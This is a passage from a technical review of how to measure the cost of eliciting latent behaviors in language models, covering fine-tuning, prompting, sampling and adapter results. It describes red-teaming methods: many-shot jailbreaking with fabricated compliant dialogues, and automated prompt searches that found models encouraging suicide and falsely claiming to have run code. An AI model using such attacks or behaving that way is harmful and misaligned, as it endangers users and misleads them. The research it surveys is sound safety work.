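Donoway and colleagues work out EDL for several idealized learners. They offer these toy models as illustrations, not as proofs about neural networks.

If the training labels are random, a model can't learn anything from them that helps with new data. With k equally likely labels, the best possible loss is log₂ k bits per example before, during and after training, so EDL is zero. The toy model assumes a learner that keeps its predictions close to uniform. A real network that memorizes random answers may become overconfident on new questions, which raises its test loss and makes EDL negative. Stopping training early usually prevents this.

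In the toy model that best explains elicitation, a learner already has a list of possible rules but hasn't identified which one applies. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably answer "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example can show which kind of answer is wanted. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and only one of them fits the first example. The learner gave that label a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding it takes 10 bits. The example identifies the rule, so the learner makes no more mistakes and the total EDL is 10 bits. The rule's complexity doesn't affect this figure, because the learner already has the rule and only needs to select it.

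These 10 bits can come from a single yes-or-no label. One of Donoway and colleagues' propositions limits an example's contribution to log₂ of the number of possible labels, which would be one bit here, but only on average. If 1,023 of the rules predict "no" and the label is "yes", the label takes 10 bits to encode. The assumption that a language model behaves like a learner with a list is more doubtful, because gradient descent on one example changes many weights slightly and is not guaranteed to pick out the right rule.

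Teaching looks different if a task consists of many separate pieces. Let there be K concepts, each of which the learner knows after one example, and let knowing a concept lower the loss on its examples by Δ bits. If the examples are random draws, the expected EDL after n of them is approximately

EDL ≈ KΔ · [1 − (1 + n/K) · e^(−n/K)]

For 100 concepts and a Δ of 2 bits, EDL per example is 0.09 bits after 10 examples, 0.60 bits after 179 and 0.20 bits after 1,000. It is low at first because the learner still fails on most test questions, so what it has seen improves the final model only a little on average. As the learner covers more concepts, the test loss falls and each example contributes more. EDL per example peaks when the number of examples is about 1.79 times the number of concepts, at which point the learner has seen roughly 83 percent of the concepts. It then falls because most further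 examples repeat what the learner already knows.

The format of the answers can hide this rising phase. Suppose every answer in a dataset sits inside the same sentence, which takes 30 bits to encode the first time and almost none afterwards. Learning the sentence adds about 30 bits to EDL once, or 30/n bits per example. With small datasets, EDL per example then falls steadily as n grows, as it would if the examples were eliciting a latent capability, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject. The rise may appear only with larger datasets, when the model begins to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer tokens or teaching the format beforehand. This would matter a great deal for a dataset like LIMA's, whose examples teach mostly format and style according to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

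A behavior that appears only in unusual situations will have a tiny EDL when measured on broad data, whether it was latent or new. For example, if a rule saves 2 bits but applies to only 1 percent of inputs, learning it improves the average loss by 0.02 bits. The training and test data should therefore come from the situations in which the behavior matters.

### Experiments on language models

*Bits That Count*, a paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, reports EDL measurements on language models of several families and sizes. According to Donoway and colleagues' January 2026 outline of the experiments, the models included Llama 3 with 1 to 8 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 14 billion, and TinyStories-1B with 1 billion. The tasks were arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning.

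The measurements fell into two patterns:

| | Elicitation | Teaching |
|---|---|---|
| EDL per token as the dataset grows | falls from the start | rises at first |
| Total EDL for a given improvement | small | large |
| EDL per trained parameter above which LoRA does clearly worse | about 0.01 to 0.1 bits | more than 1 bit |

*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a capability takes "orders of magnitude" less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach a large fraction of a model's maximum performance.

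Showing that one of the two patterns comes from latent capabilities requires evidence beyond the patterns themselves, since it would be circular to call a task "elicitation" because the model learns it quickly. The researchers therefore changed what a model knew before the measurement. In one experiment, they first taught a model to multiply using operator notation and then measured EDL on the target task. The pattern changed from teaching to elicitation, and the amount of information needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100.

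This is the best evidence that EDL responds to what is already in the weights, because the researchers changed the model's prior knowledge themselves. There are two reasons to interpret the factor of 10 to 100 cautiously. The model still needed the information, but the earlier training had already supplied much of it. Training on multiplication also accustoms a model to answering with numbers, so part of the factor may reflect that familiarity rather than knowledge of multiplication.

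In another control, the researchers shuffled the labels so that questions no longer went with their own answers, and EDL fell to nearly zero. This confirms that EDL does not simply measure how much training took place. A model could still learn the format of the shuffled answers and which answers are common. Since EDL was nearly zero anyway, learning these probably contributed little to the results on the tasks where the researchers ran this control.

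The shape of the curve is weaker evidence than the size of the gap, because it depends on which dataset sizes a researcher tries. If someone trains on n examples and the loss falls in a straight line over the first m, EDL per example is n/m bits while n is smaller than m, and m/n bits afterwards. For both behaviors in the earlier example, it rises and then falls, peaking at 10 examples for the fast one and 1,000 for the slow one. A researcher whose smallest dataset had 50 examples would see only the falling part of the fast curve and might take it for a different kind of learning. The curve falls from the beginning only if the first example produces most of the drop in loss. So even if the measurements are right, the two patterns may not restore a sharp line between eliciting and teaching.

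### Bits per trained parameter

The last row of the table concerns LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights. *Bits That Count* uses EDL to predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. For teaching, the reason seems to be that an adapter can store only so much, and performance suffers when a task requires more. *How Many Bits Can an Adapter Write?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) found that adapters store a couple of bits per trained parameter, although the number of parameters alone does not predict the total well. It measured how much an adapter can memorize rather than EDL, but its figure is consistent with a teaching threshold somewhat above 1 bit.

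The same explanation does not work for elicitation. At 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter, an adapter would be using at most about 5 percent of the capacity that Tan and colleagues measured, so it can hardly be full. More likely, a very small adapter cannot change the network's computation in the right places, and the threshold is small because it is a small EDL divided by the number of parameters. Donoway and colleagues leave the theoretical basis of both thresholds open. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured the cost of elicitation by the number of trained parameters.

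### How the training setup affects EDL

EDL depends on the training algorithm as well as the model and the data. Donoway and colleagues show this by training a linear regression at two learning rates, one a tenth of the other. With enough training, both runs reach the same solution, but the slower run makes worse predictions along the way, so its MDL and EDL are higher. A poorly chosen learning rate can therefore make a latent behavior look like one the model had to be taught.

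This example also raises a problem for the usual description of EDL as information that the weights have absorbed. The two runs end with the same weights, which must contain the same information, but their EDL differs. EDL is more accurately described as the amount of information a particular training run used to reach its final weights. It is still a reasonable measure of cost, as long as researchers hold the algorithm fixed when they compare models or tasks.

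Batch size also affects the EDL. Most training runs process several examples before each weight update, and every example in a batch counts at the model's loss before that update. With batches of 32, the fast behavior from the earlier example would have an EDL of at least 64 bits, even if one example were enough to bring it out. Yang and colleagues use a different scheme, in which Alice and Bob run the full training procedure on all the answers sent so far before they encode the next block. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* also uses blocks, to keep the computation manageable, and increases their size exponentially to reduce the estimation error. The same model and data can therefore yield different numbers of bits under different schemes.

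The order of the examples makes no difference on average if they are independent random draws, but it can change the result of a single run. The standard deviation of EDL grows roughly with the square root of n. If the loss on individual examples has a standard deviation of 1 bit, the total over 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 32 bits. Estimating the final loss from 1,000 test examples adds an error of the same size. The fast behavior's EDL of 11 bits would be too small to distinguish from this noise. To measure such small amounts, researchers need small training sets, large test sets and averages over many runs. A deliberate order, such as from easy to difficult examples, can also change the expected result. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* similarly notes that language models learn English better from left to right than in reverse, although classical information theory assigns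 both directions the same total information.

EDL also uses the loss on reference answers, whereas the performance threshold δ usually applies to the text a model generates. During training, the model predicts each token of an answer from the correct tokens before it, but in use it continues from its own output, where one early mistake can ruin the rest. A model with a low final loss may therefore still fail at a long task.

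Finally, EDL counts only the labels and leaves out the training algorithm, no matter how much work the algorithm does. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* discusses AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules and self-play, without human data. If Alice had trained AlphaZero, Bob could repeat the whole process without receiving any labels, so the prequential code length would be zero even though the system had learned a great deal. Donoway and colleagues limit their analysis to supervised fine-tuning and say that extending it to reinforcement learning requires further development. Until someone extends the definition, EDL cannot be used to determine whether reinforcement learning on mathematics problems elicits a pretrained model's reasoning or teaches it to reason.

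## Costs measured with the weights unchanged: prompts, examples and repeated samples

Measuring EDL requires fine-tuning, which most people who use language models never do. They reword the request, add examples or ask again. These methods leave the weights unchanged, and each has a cost we can count.

### Units of prompting effort

Prompt length is the simplest measure, counted in tokens or, for Vergara-Browne and colleagues' prompt programs, in compressed bits. Researchers can also count the worked examples in the prompt, the wordings they tried before one worked, or the hours of human or computer time spent searching. These measures can give very different results for the same behavior. A 20-token sentence that brings out a behavior is easy to copy, even if a search program had to try a million prompts to find it.

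The number of examples is a convenient unit because the same examples can go into a prompt or a fine-tuning set, so researchers can compare the two methods directly. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil et al., 2024) used this unit. Its prompts contained made-up dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, followed by a real harmful request. Five dialogues failed to elicit the behavior from Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but 256 elicited it consistently. The number of examples in a prompt is limited by how much text the model can read at once.

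Hours of search are the hardest to compare, because they depend on skill, hardware and earlier work. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes models trained to write prompts that elicit a behavior described in words. The training is expensive, but the trained model can then propose prompts for many behaviors without starting from scratch each time. The cost per behavior therefore depends on how many behaviors the model is used for.

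### One question in many wordings

The number of wordings tested matters even when nobody is trying to trick the model. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models the same questions in several wordings. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks for a change in meaning. The models always chose their most probable next token, so a change in the answer came from the wording, not chance.

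The table shows the percentages of questions that a model answered correctly in the original wording, in at least one wording, and in every wording. SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are tests of factual knowledge.

| Model and test | Original | At least one | Every |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B, TruthfulQA | 35.7 | 63.0 | 16.9 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 49.2 | 25.0 |
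| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 31.0 | 7.6 |

Average accuracy barely reflects this. It usually changed by less than 5 points between the original wording and the paraphrases, because newly correct answers largely offset newly incorrect ones.

Faghih and colleagues call the "at least one" score a model's latent capability and the "every" score its reliable capability. In terms of elicitation cost, the first score counts answers that appear within a budget of several wordings, and the second counts answers that appear whichever wording a user chooses. The budget is smaller for some questions because discarding bad paraphrases leaves them with fewer wordings.

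The "at least one" score probably overstates what the models know, because every additional wording is another chance to guess right and a paraphrase may contain a hint. Human annotators agreed with the checks on 92 to 98 percent of about 1,250 pairs, but occasional errors matter more for a whole set than for a single paraphrase. If one paraphrase in twenty changes the meaning, a set of ten has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one that does. The mathematics results are harder to use because the paper gives conflicting figures for the "every" score. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 gets 70.0 percent in one table and 87.2 percent in another.

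Faghih and colleagues also had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of them gave more correct answers. They interpret this as a partial recovery of latent knowledge, but some of the models may have given more correct answers simply because they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5 declined to answer far less often, so its correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 percent while its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from about 19 to 15 percent. GPT-4.1 fits their interpretation better, since its accuracy on attempted questions rose slightly, from 44 to 45 percent.

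### Automated searches for prompts

People can try only so many wordings by hand, so researchers have begun to automate the search. In *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025), Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at the nonprofit lab Transluce used reinforcement learning to train agents that write realistic prompts. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, which profiles the lab, the team searched for behaviors in Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, and found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

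When a behavior is very rare, almost every prompt fails and the agent has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore guided the search with the propensity bound, a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a given description. A lower bound on how often a behavior occurs gives an upper bound on the number of samples needed to see it.

Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) ran the later, much larger search and published more than 1,300 behavior patterns and 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models in *WeirdChat*. One method used access to a model's internals to evolve prompts toward a behavior, and the other generated and tested prompts in bulk. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat in Russian, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B encouraged a user to commit suicide to spare his family the cost of his care. All of these behaviors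 appear in response to a single message. Some occur in 1 percent of the responses to a prompt, and others occur in almost all of them.

A search on this scale also turns up responses that pass only because the test for success is flawed. Chowdhury and colleagues used a model to judge the responses, and an early version of this judge counted advice to put ice on the skin as recommending self-harm. They revised the judge's instructions over several rounds until its verdicts matched those of people who had read the transcripts.

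*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code that it did not run, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. The paper's fine-tuning test separated these behaviors in the same way.

Finding a prompt that works does not explain why it works. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) found that even prompts with no connection to a task can steer a model's behavior on it. The study used separate questions for finding prompts and for the final test, an important precaution against mistaking lucky prompts for good ones. If 1,000 prompts all have a true accuracy of 50 percent and each is tried on its own random sample of 100 questions, the best will score about 66 percent by luck.

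A prompt found by search may also be unlikely to occur in ordinary use. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, point out that fixed test sets miss rare failures, while optimized prompts are often strings that real users are unlikely to type. They search instead for categories of questions that make a model misbehave, which are more likely to come up in practice. We can infer from a low search cost that a determined person can elicit a behavior, but not how often it will appear by accident.

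### Memorized text as a test case

Research on memorization already uses definitions of this kind to decide whether a model has memorized a particular text from its training data, such as a copyrighted passage. A model can repeat a passage from its prompt without having memorized it, so a useful definition has to limit the prompt.

Schwarzschild and co-workers did this in 2024 with the adversarial compression ratio. For a text y and the shortest prompt x* that makes the model output exactly y,

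ratio = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in x*)

A text counts as memorized if some prompt shorter than the text produces it, which means the ratio of the text's length to that of the shortest such prompt is greater than 1. If the shortest prompt that produces a 24-token quotation has 6 tokens, the ratio is 4 and the quotation counts as memorized, but if that prompt has 30 tokens, the ratio is 0.8 and the quotation doesn't count. This is the general cost definition with prompt length as the resource, exact reproduction as the threshold and the length of the text as the budget. This budget is less arbitrary than most because a longer prompt could contain the whole text.

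As with program length, the search for x* can miss a shorter solution, so a measured ratio is only a lower bound on the true one. Counting tokens also favors the prompt, because its tokens can carry more information than the quotation's. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a freely chosen token carries up to 15.6 bits, so a 6-token prompt carries up to 94 bits. If the quotation is predictable enough for the model to encode at 3 bits per token, its 24 tokens take 72 bits. The ratio is 4 in tokens but could be below 1 in bits. A ratio above 1 is therefore convincing only if texts that the model has never seen don't reach it. Schwarzschild and co-workers tested random strings and news published after the model's training. Their search did not find prompts shorter than these texts, as it did for famous quotations.

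Hayes and co-workers (2024) count queries instead. Earlier tests typically gave a model the beginning of a training passage and continued it with the most probable token at each step. This test can fail because of a single token. Suppose the model gives 49 tokens of a passage a probability of 0.99 each, but gives the remaining one 0.4 and a different token 0.6. Choosing the most probable token will never reproduce the passage, but random sampling will with probability 0.99⁴⁹ × 0.4, or about 24 percent of the time.

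Under their definition, a passage is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent queries produce it at least once with probability p or more. If one query succeeds with probability q, the condition is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p

The passage in the example needs 11 queries for a 95 percent chance of being produced at least once, so it is (11, 0.95)-extractable but not (10, 0.95)-extractable. Anyone who uses this definition has to state the number of queries and the probability, rather than say only that a model "can" produce a text.

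Researchers can calculate q for memorized text without drawing any samples. Only one output is correct, so q is the product of its token probabilities. For most other behaviors, they have to estimate q by sampling, because there are too many correct outputs to add up all their probabilities. A mathematics problem, for example, has correct solutions in countless wordings.

### How many samples it takes to see a rare behavior

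The same formula gives the number of samples. If a behavior appears in each independent sample with probability p, all n samples miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, we need (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, and therefore

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation holds for small p because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p. For p = 0.001, the exact answer is 2,995 samples.

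| Probability per sample | Samples for a 50% chance | Samples for a 95% chance | Samples for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7 | 29 | 44 |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 693,147 | about 3 million | about 4.6 million |

Statisticians also use this result in reverse and call it the rule of three. If a behavior does not appear in n samples, its probability is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. A thousand samples without the behavior therefore rule out rates above about 0.3 percent, but not lower rates. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* describes the difference in scale between evaluation and deployment as a major difficulty, since an evaluation may cover only thousands of examples. A behavior with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in 3,000 test samples, but we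 would expect it 1,000 times in a billion uses.

The formula assumes independent samples from a fixed source, an assumption that is often wrong. A behavior with an average rate of 1 percent might occur in 1 percent of the responses to every prompt, or in every response to one prompt in a hundred. In the second case, sampling one prompt 300 times reveals the behavior only if that prompt is one of those that elicit it. Prompt searches also break the assumption. An evolutionary search builds new prompts from old ones, so a million attempts would explore far less than a million unrelated prompts. If a million independent attempts all failed, the rate would be below 3 in a million with 95 percent confidence, but a million failures in an evolutionary search don't justify that bound. Even a valid bound would apply only to the kind of prompt that the search generates.

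### pass@k

For tasks with an automatic test of success, researchers usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a single problem with success probability p, it equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and the score on a benchmark is the average over all problems. Running exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate. The Codex paper therefore drew a larger number n per problem, counted the c correct ones and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

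pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In that paper, OpenAI's model solved 28.8 percent of the programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2 percent with 100 samples per problem, without any change to its weights.

pass@k treats checking as free. If a program can run each answer against a set of tests, that is nearly true. If a person has to read 100 proofs to find the correct one, most of the cost is in the reading, and pass@100 leaves it out.

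The average also doesn't show which problems a model solves. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore sort individual problems by their success probability. They put a problem in the "null set" if its probability is below 0.023, which is the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 128 failures (3/128). They call a problem "feasible" if its probability is at least 0.125, so that eight samples contain one correct answer on average. They chose the higher threshold to exclude lucky guesses.

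These labels are stronger than the numbers justify. Wang and colleagues treat success on a null-set problem as effectively impossible, but if each sample has a 2 percent chance of success, 149 samples give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. And if the chance per sample is exactly 1/8, all eight samples fail about a third of the time. The thresholds are useful as stated sampling budgets, roughly 8 samples for "can" and more than 128 for "cannot", but the model does not change suddenly at either one.

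### Accessible support and the reward a rare behavior needs

Li and Liu's accessible support, the set of behaviors a model can practically produce under finite budgets, extends this idea from sampling to search and training. It depends on the model, the way of choosing tokens, the test of success and the available computing power. They distinguish four situations, or regimes, that post-training can face:

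| Regime | Before post-training | What post-training has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration-covered elicitation | The behavior is common, and the examples cover it | Make it more consistent |
| Tail reweighting | It is rare, but appears in a large enough number of samples | Find the rare successes and make them common |
| Barrier-crossing discovery | It requires a chain of unlikely intermediate steps | Change how the model reaches an answer, for instance with search, tools or rewards for single steps |
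| Unsupported | It has no probability at all | Supply new information |

Li and Liu count the first two as elicitation. The second, which makes a rare success common, is easy to mistake for creating a capability because it can raise a benchmark score enormously. Li and Liu suggest checking whether the original model produces the behavior when sampled more times.

How far can training move a rare behavior? In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward R for each answer but pays a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities p₀. A constant β sets the size of the penalty. The best possible trade-off gives an answer y to a prompt x the probability

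q(y | x) = p₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing this expression for a rare answer a by the one for a common answer b removes Z(x), and taking logarithms gives

ln [q(a) / q(b)] = ln [p₀(a) / p₀(b)] + [R(a) − R(b)] / β

The rare answer a becomes more likely than the common answer b when its reward is higher by more than β · ln [p₀(b) / p₀(a)]. This threshold is β ln 1000, or about 6.9β, if a starts out 1,000 times rarer than b, and about 13.8β if it starts out a million times rarer.

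A behavior that is 1,000 times rarer takes about 1,000 times as many samples to find, but the reward needed to elicit it rises by only 6.9β. With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and a β of 0.1, correct answers can overtake wrong ones that were up to 22,000 times as common. This helps explain why reinforcement learning can seem to create an ability that the pretrained model lacked.

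The formula, though, describes the best possible result, which a training run may not reach because it can reward only the answers the model produces. Wang and colleagues, for example, drew eight answers per problem at each training step. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 1,000, only about one group of eight in 125 will contain one, and the others give the algorithm no correct answer to reinforce. They also left the penalty out of the training objective, which corresponds to a β of zero. In theory, any advantage in reward would then be enough, so the only limit is what the model samples.

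The boundary between a tail and a barrier also depends on the number of samples. A solution with five steps, each of which succeeds 30 percent of the time, succeeds with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24 percent. That looks like a barrier at 128 samples but like an ordinary tail at 2,000. With 20 such steps, a 95 percent chance of success would take about 86 billion samples, too many for the solution to count as accessible.

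### Do base models catch up when they get more attempts?

In the most prominent use of pass@k in this debate, Yue and co-workers asked in 2025 whether reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers gives a model reasoning abilities that its base model lacked. They compared base models, mainly from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with versions trained by reinforcement learning. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to hundreds of samples per problem and sometimes more.

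The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem. With more attempts, the base models caught up and often overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. Yue and co-workers concluded that training had made good solutions more likely but had not extended the range of problems the model could solve, and had even narrowed it. Their test could detect an expansion, because models that learned from a stronger model's outputs did solve problems beyond their base model's range.

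Wang and colleagues explain the crossing curves by changes in the model's probability of solving each problem. Training may push some of these probabilities toward one and others toward zero. For example, a model might solve one problem with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.02 before training, then with probabilities 0.95 and 0 afterward.

| | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
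| Before training | 26% | 59% | 93% |
| After training | 48% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model is better for most users, because they ask once. But someone who can check 100 answers automatically is worse off on the second problem, because after training it takes more than 100 samples to solve.

One objection to Yue and co-workers' conclusion is that a base model may reach the right answer by accident. Answers to AIME, a competition often used in these comparisons, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts about 64 percent of the time. Yue and co-workers anticipated this and read the base model's solutions to some of the hardest problems it had solved. Most of those problems had at least one solution with sound reasoning, so luck does not explain all of the model's correct answers. However, the researchers could check only a small number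 of problems by hand.

Wen and co-workers (2025) turned the objection into a stricter measure, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, the model trained with reinforcement learning stayed ahead on AIME problems even at large k. They used another language model to judge the reasoning, and with many samples even a good judge can accept a solution with bad reasoning. If 50 of 1,000 samples reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of such solutions, there is a 92 percent chance that it accepts at least one. But these errors would mostly help the base model, because it guesses more, so they don't easily explain why the trained model stayed ahead.

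Other replies concern how the models were trained. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and co-workers trained a small model for much longer than usual and on more kinds of tasks. On some tasks, the starting model failed at every number of samples they tried, while the trained model succeeded. Zhu and co-workers (2025) found that penalizing wrong answers without rewarding correct ones improved pass@k for k up to 256. So the losses at large k that Yue and co-workers measured depend at least partly on the algorithm, the length of training and the choice of tasks.

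To show directly how new abilities could arise, Wang and colleagues invented tasks in four algebraic systems, such as adding the positions of three lettered rotors, so that a model could not have memorized the answers. They trained models only on single operations, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. A model that gets each of five steps right 30 percent of the time solves the whole problem in 0.24 percent of attempts. If it gets each step right 70 percent of the time, it solves the problem in 17 percent of attempts. Training on single operations can therefore make a model far better at long problems, even if it never sees one in training.

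In the experiment, 22.6 percent of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts became feasible, with an average success rate of 0.60. Lucky guesses probably explain little of this, since the rotor task, for instance, has 17,576 possible answers. Success on the whole problem also correlated with the product of the success rates on its steps, at between 0.69 and 0.96. However, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

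Wang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities, because they hold that a model lacks a capability if it fails "despite exhaustive sampling". But 128 samples are not exhaustive. In their example, a problem with a 0.24 percent success probability before training has a 27 percent chance of being solved at least once in 128 attempts, and about 1,230 attempts would raise that chance to 95 percent. After training, 17 attempts would be enough. Training reduces the number of attempts needed by a factor of more than 70, which is a large change, but it doesn't justify treating a capability as absent when 128 attempts fail.

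Their experiment also provides little evidence about pretraining, because most of their starting models had already been instruction-tuned. Testing Yue and co-workers' claim about base models in the same way would require starting from pretrained checkpoints and drawing thousands of samples on each problem that seemed impossible.

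## Costs measured by changing the weights: parameters, examples and training steps

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can make a rare behavior more common, whereas drawing thousands of samples can only reveal the behavior. Researchers measure the cost of fine-tuning in trained parameters, examples, training steps or computing power, and a run can be small by one of these measures but large by another.

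### What each unit counts

The number of trained parameters is the number of weights, original or added, that a training run may change. The number of distinct examples is the number of different problems or demonstrations the run uses. A gradient step is one update to the weights, calculated from a batch of examples. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic, usually reported in GPU hours or dollars.

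The number of training steps and the number of examples differ mainly because a run can reuse its examples. With ten examples and a batch size of ten, each pass through the data is one step, so 500 passes make 500 steps with only ten distinct examples. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates new answers at every step, so a single problem can supply any amount of training text.

Training only a few parameters takes about two thirds as much compute as full fine-tuning on the same text. For a network with N weights, full fine-tuning takes about 6N operations per token: 2N to run the network, 2N to pass the error back through the layers and 2N to work out the change to each weight. Freezing almost all the weights saves only the last 2N, so a run that trains 13 parameters in a model with 7 billion still takes about 4N operations per token.

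The dollar cost of training depends on which model it starts from. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train LoRA adapters for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. After 450 steps, their best version solved 13 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, compared with 7 before training. Reproducing that version costs about $9, and all the experiments in the paper cost $526. Neither figure includes the earlier training in which the starting model learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek R1, a far larger model.

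### Training a few randomly chosen parameters

For *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), Donoway and co-workers picked parameters at random, trained only those and left the rest of the model unchanged. They scored each run by the performance gap recovered:

R(n) = (score with n trained parameters − score before training) / (score after full fine-tuning − score before training)

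Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 percent, whereas a typical LoRA adapter has millions of parameters. These results give upper bounds on the number of parameters needed.

A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at both ends, fits the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered. The reported numbers make sense only if the horizontal axis is the logarithm of n. A curve that is logistic in n itself and passes through 50 percent at 100 parameters and 95 percent at 10,000 would give 49 percent at zero parameters, where the true value is zero by definition. On a logarithmic axis, the curve is

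R / (1 − R) = (n / n₅₀)ᵏ

where n₅₀ is the number of parameters that recovers half the gap and k sets the steepness. Suppose that 100 parameters recover 50 percent and 10,000 recover 95 percent. The left side then rises from 1 to 19 while n grows by a factor of 100, so k is about 0.64. At 1,000 parameters, the left side is the square root of 19, or about 4.4, which means that 81 percent of the gap is recovered. Reaching 99 percent would take about 130,000 parameters.

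This is only an illustration, because the published results are ranges. If 10 parameters recover half the gap and 1,000 recover 95 percent, the estimate for 1,000 parameters rises from 81 percent to 95 percent. In either case, the behavior doesn't appear suddenly at any point on the curve. In their audits for hidden behaviors, Kane and colleagues compare each model with controls instead of choosing an absolute cutoff.

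The share of the gap recovered doesn't measure the gap's size. Recovering half of a 4-point gap means gaining 2 points, which could come from a change in answer format. The share also depends on how well the full fine-tuning run went. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026), average accuracy was 62.0 percent for the models before fine-tuning, 71.8 percent after full fine-tuning and 74.6 percent with a small adapter, so by this measure the adapter recovered 129 percent of the gap.

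### Thirteen parameters and 26 bytes

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, combined a very small adapter with reinforcement learning. Ordinary LoRA can't shrink far enough for this. Even at its lowest setting, it trains about 3 million parameters in Llama 3 8B. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

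The factors U, Σ and V come from W and describe the two directions in which W has the strongest effect. The matrices P are random and fixed, so training changes only the numbers v. Several weight matrices can share the same v. Qwen2.5-7B has 196 such matrices, so 196 parameters is one per matrix, and with 13 parameters, about 15 matrices share each one. Thirteen parameters at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes.

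With this update, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91 percent on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The paper's text gives the model's score before training as 76 percent, which makes the improvement about 15 points. Its results table gives 88.2 percent, a figure from an earlier paper by another group, which makes the improvement less than 4 points. Differences in prompts or answer checking might explain the discrepancy.

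For the harder benchmarks, which leave more room for improvement, Morris and colleagues trained on 8,523 difficult problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 88.2 | 64.6 | 30.1 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
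| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 38.8 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| all 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 40.4 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

On average, training 13 parameters recovered 66 percent of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 parameters recovered 87 percent. The AIME scores are rough because the competition has only 30 problems.

These results come from a model that had already been through instruction tuning, so they measure its distance from the behavior after pretraining and some post-training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematics but no instruction tuning, needed more parameters. It recovered 29 percent of the improvement with 196 parameters and 70 percent with 392. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Within the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer parameters to reach 95 percent of their best score.

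### Why the training signal changes the cost

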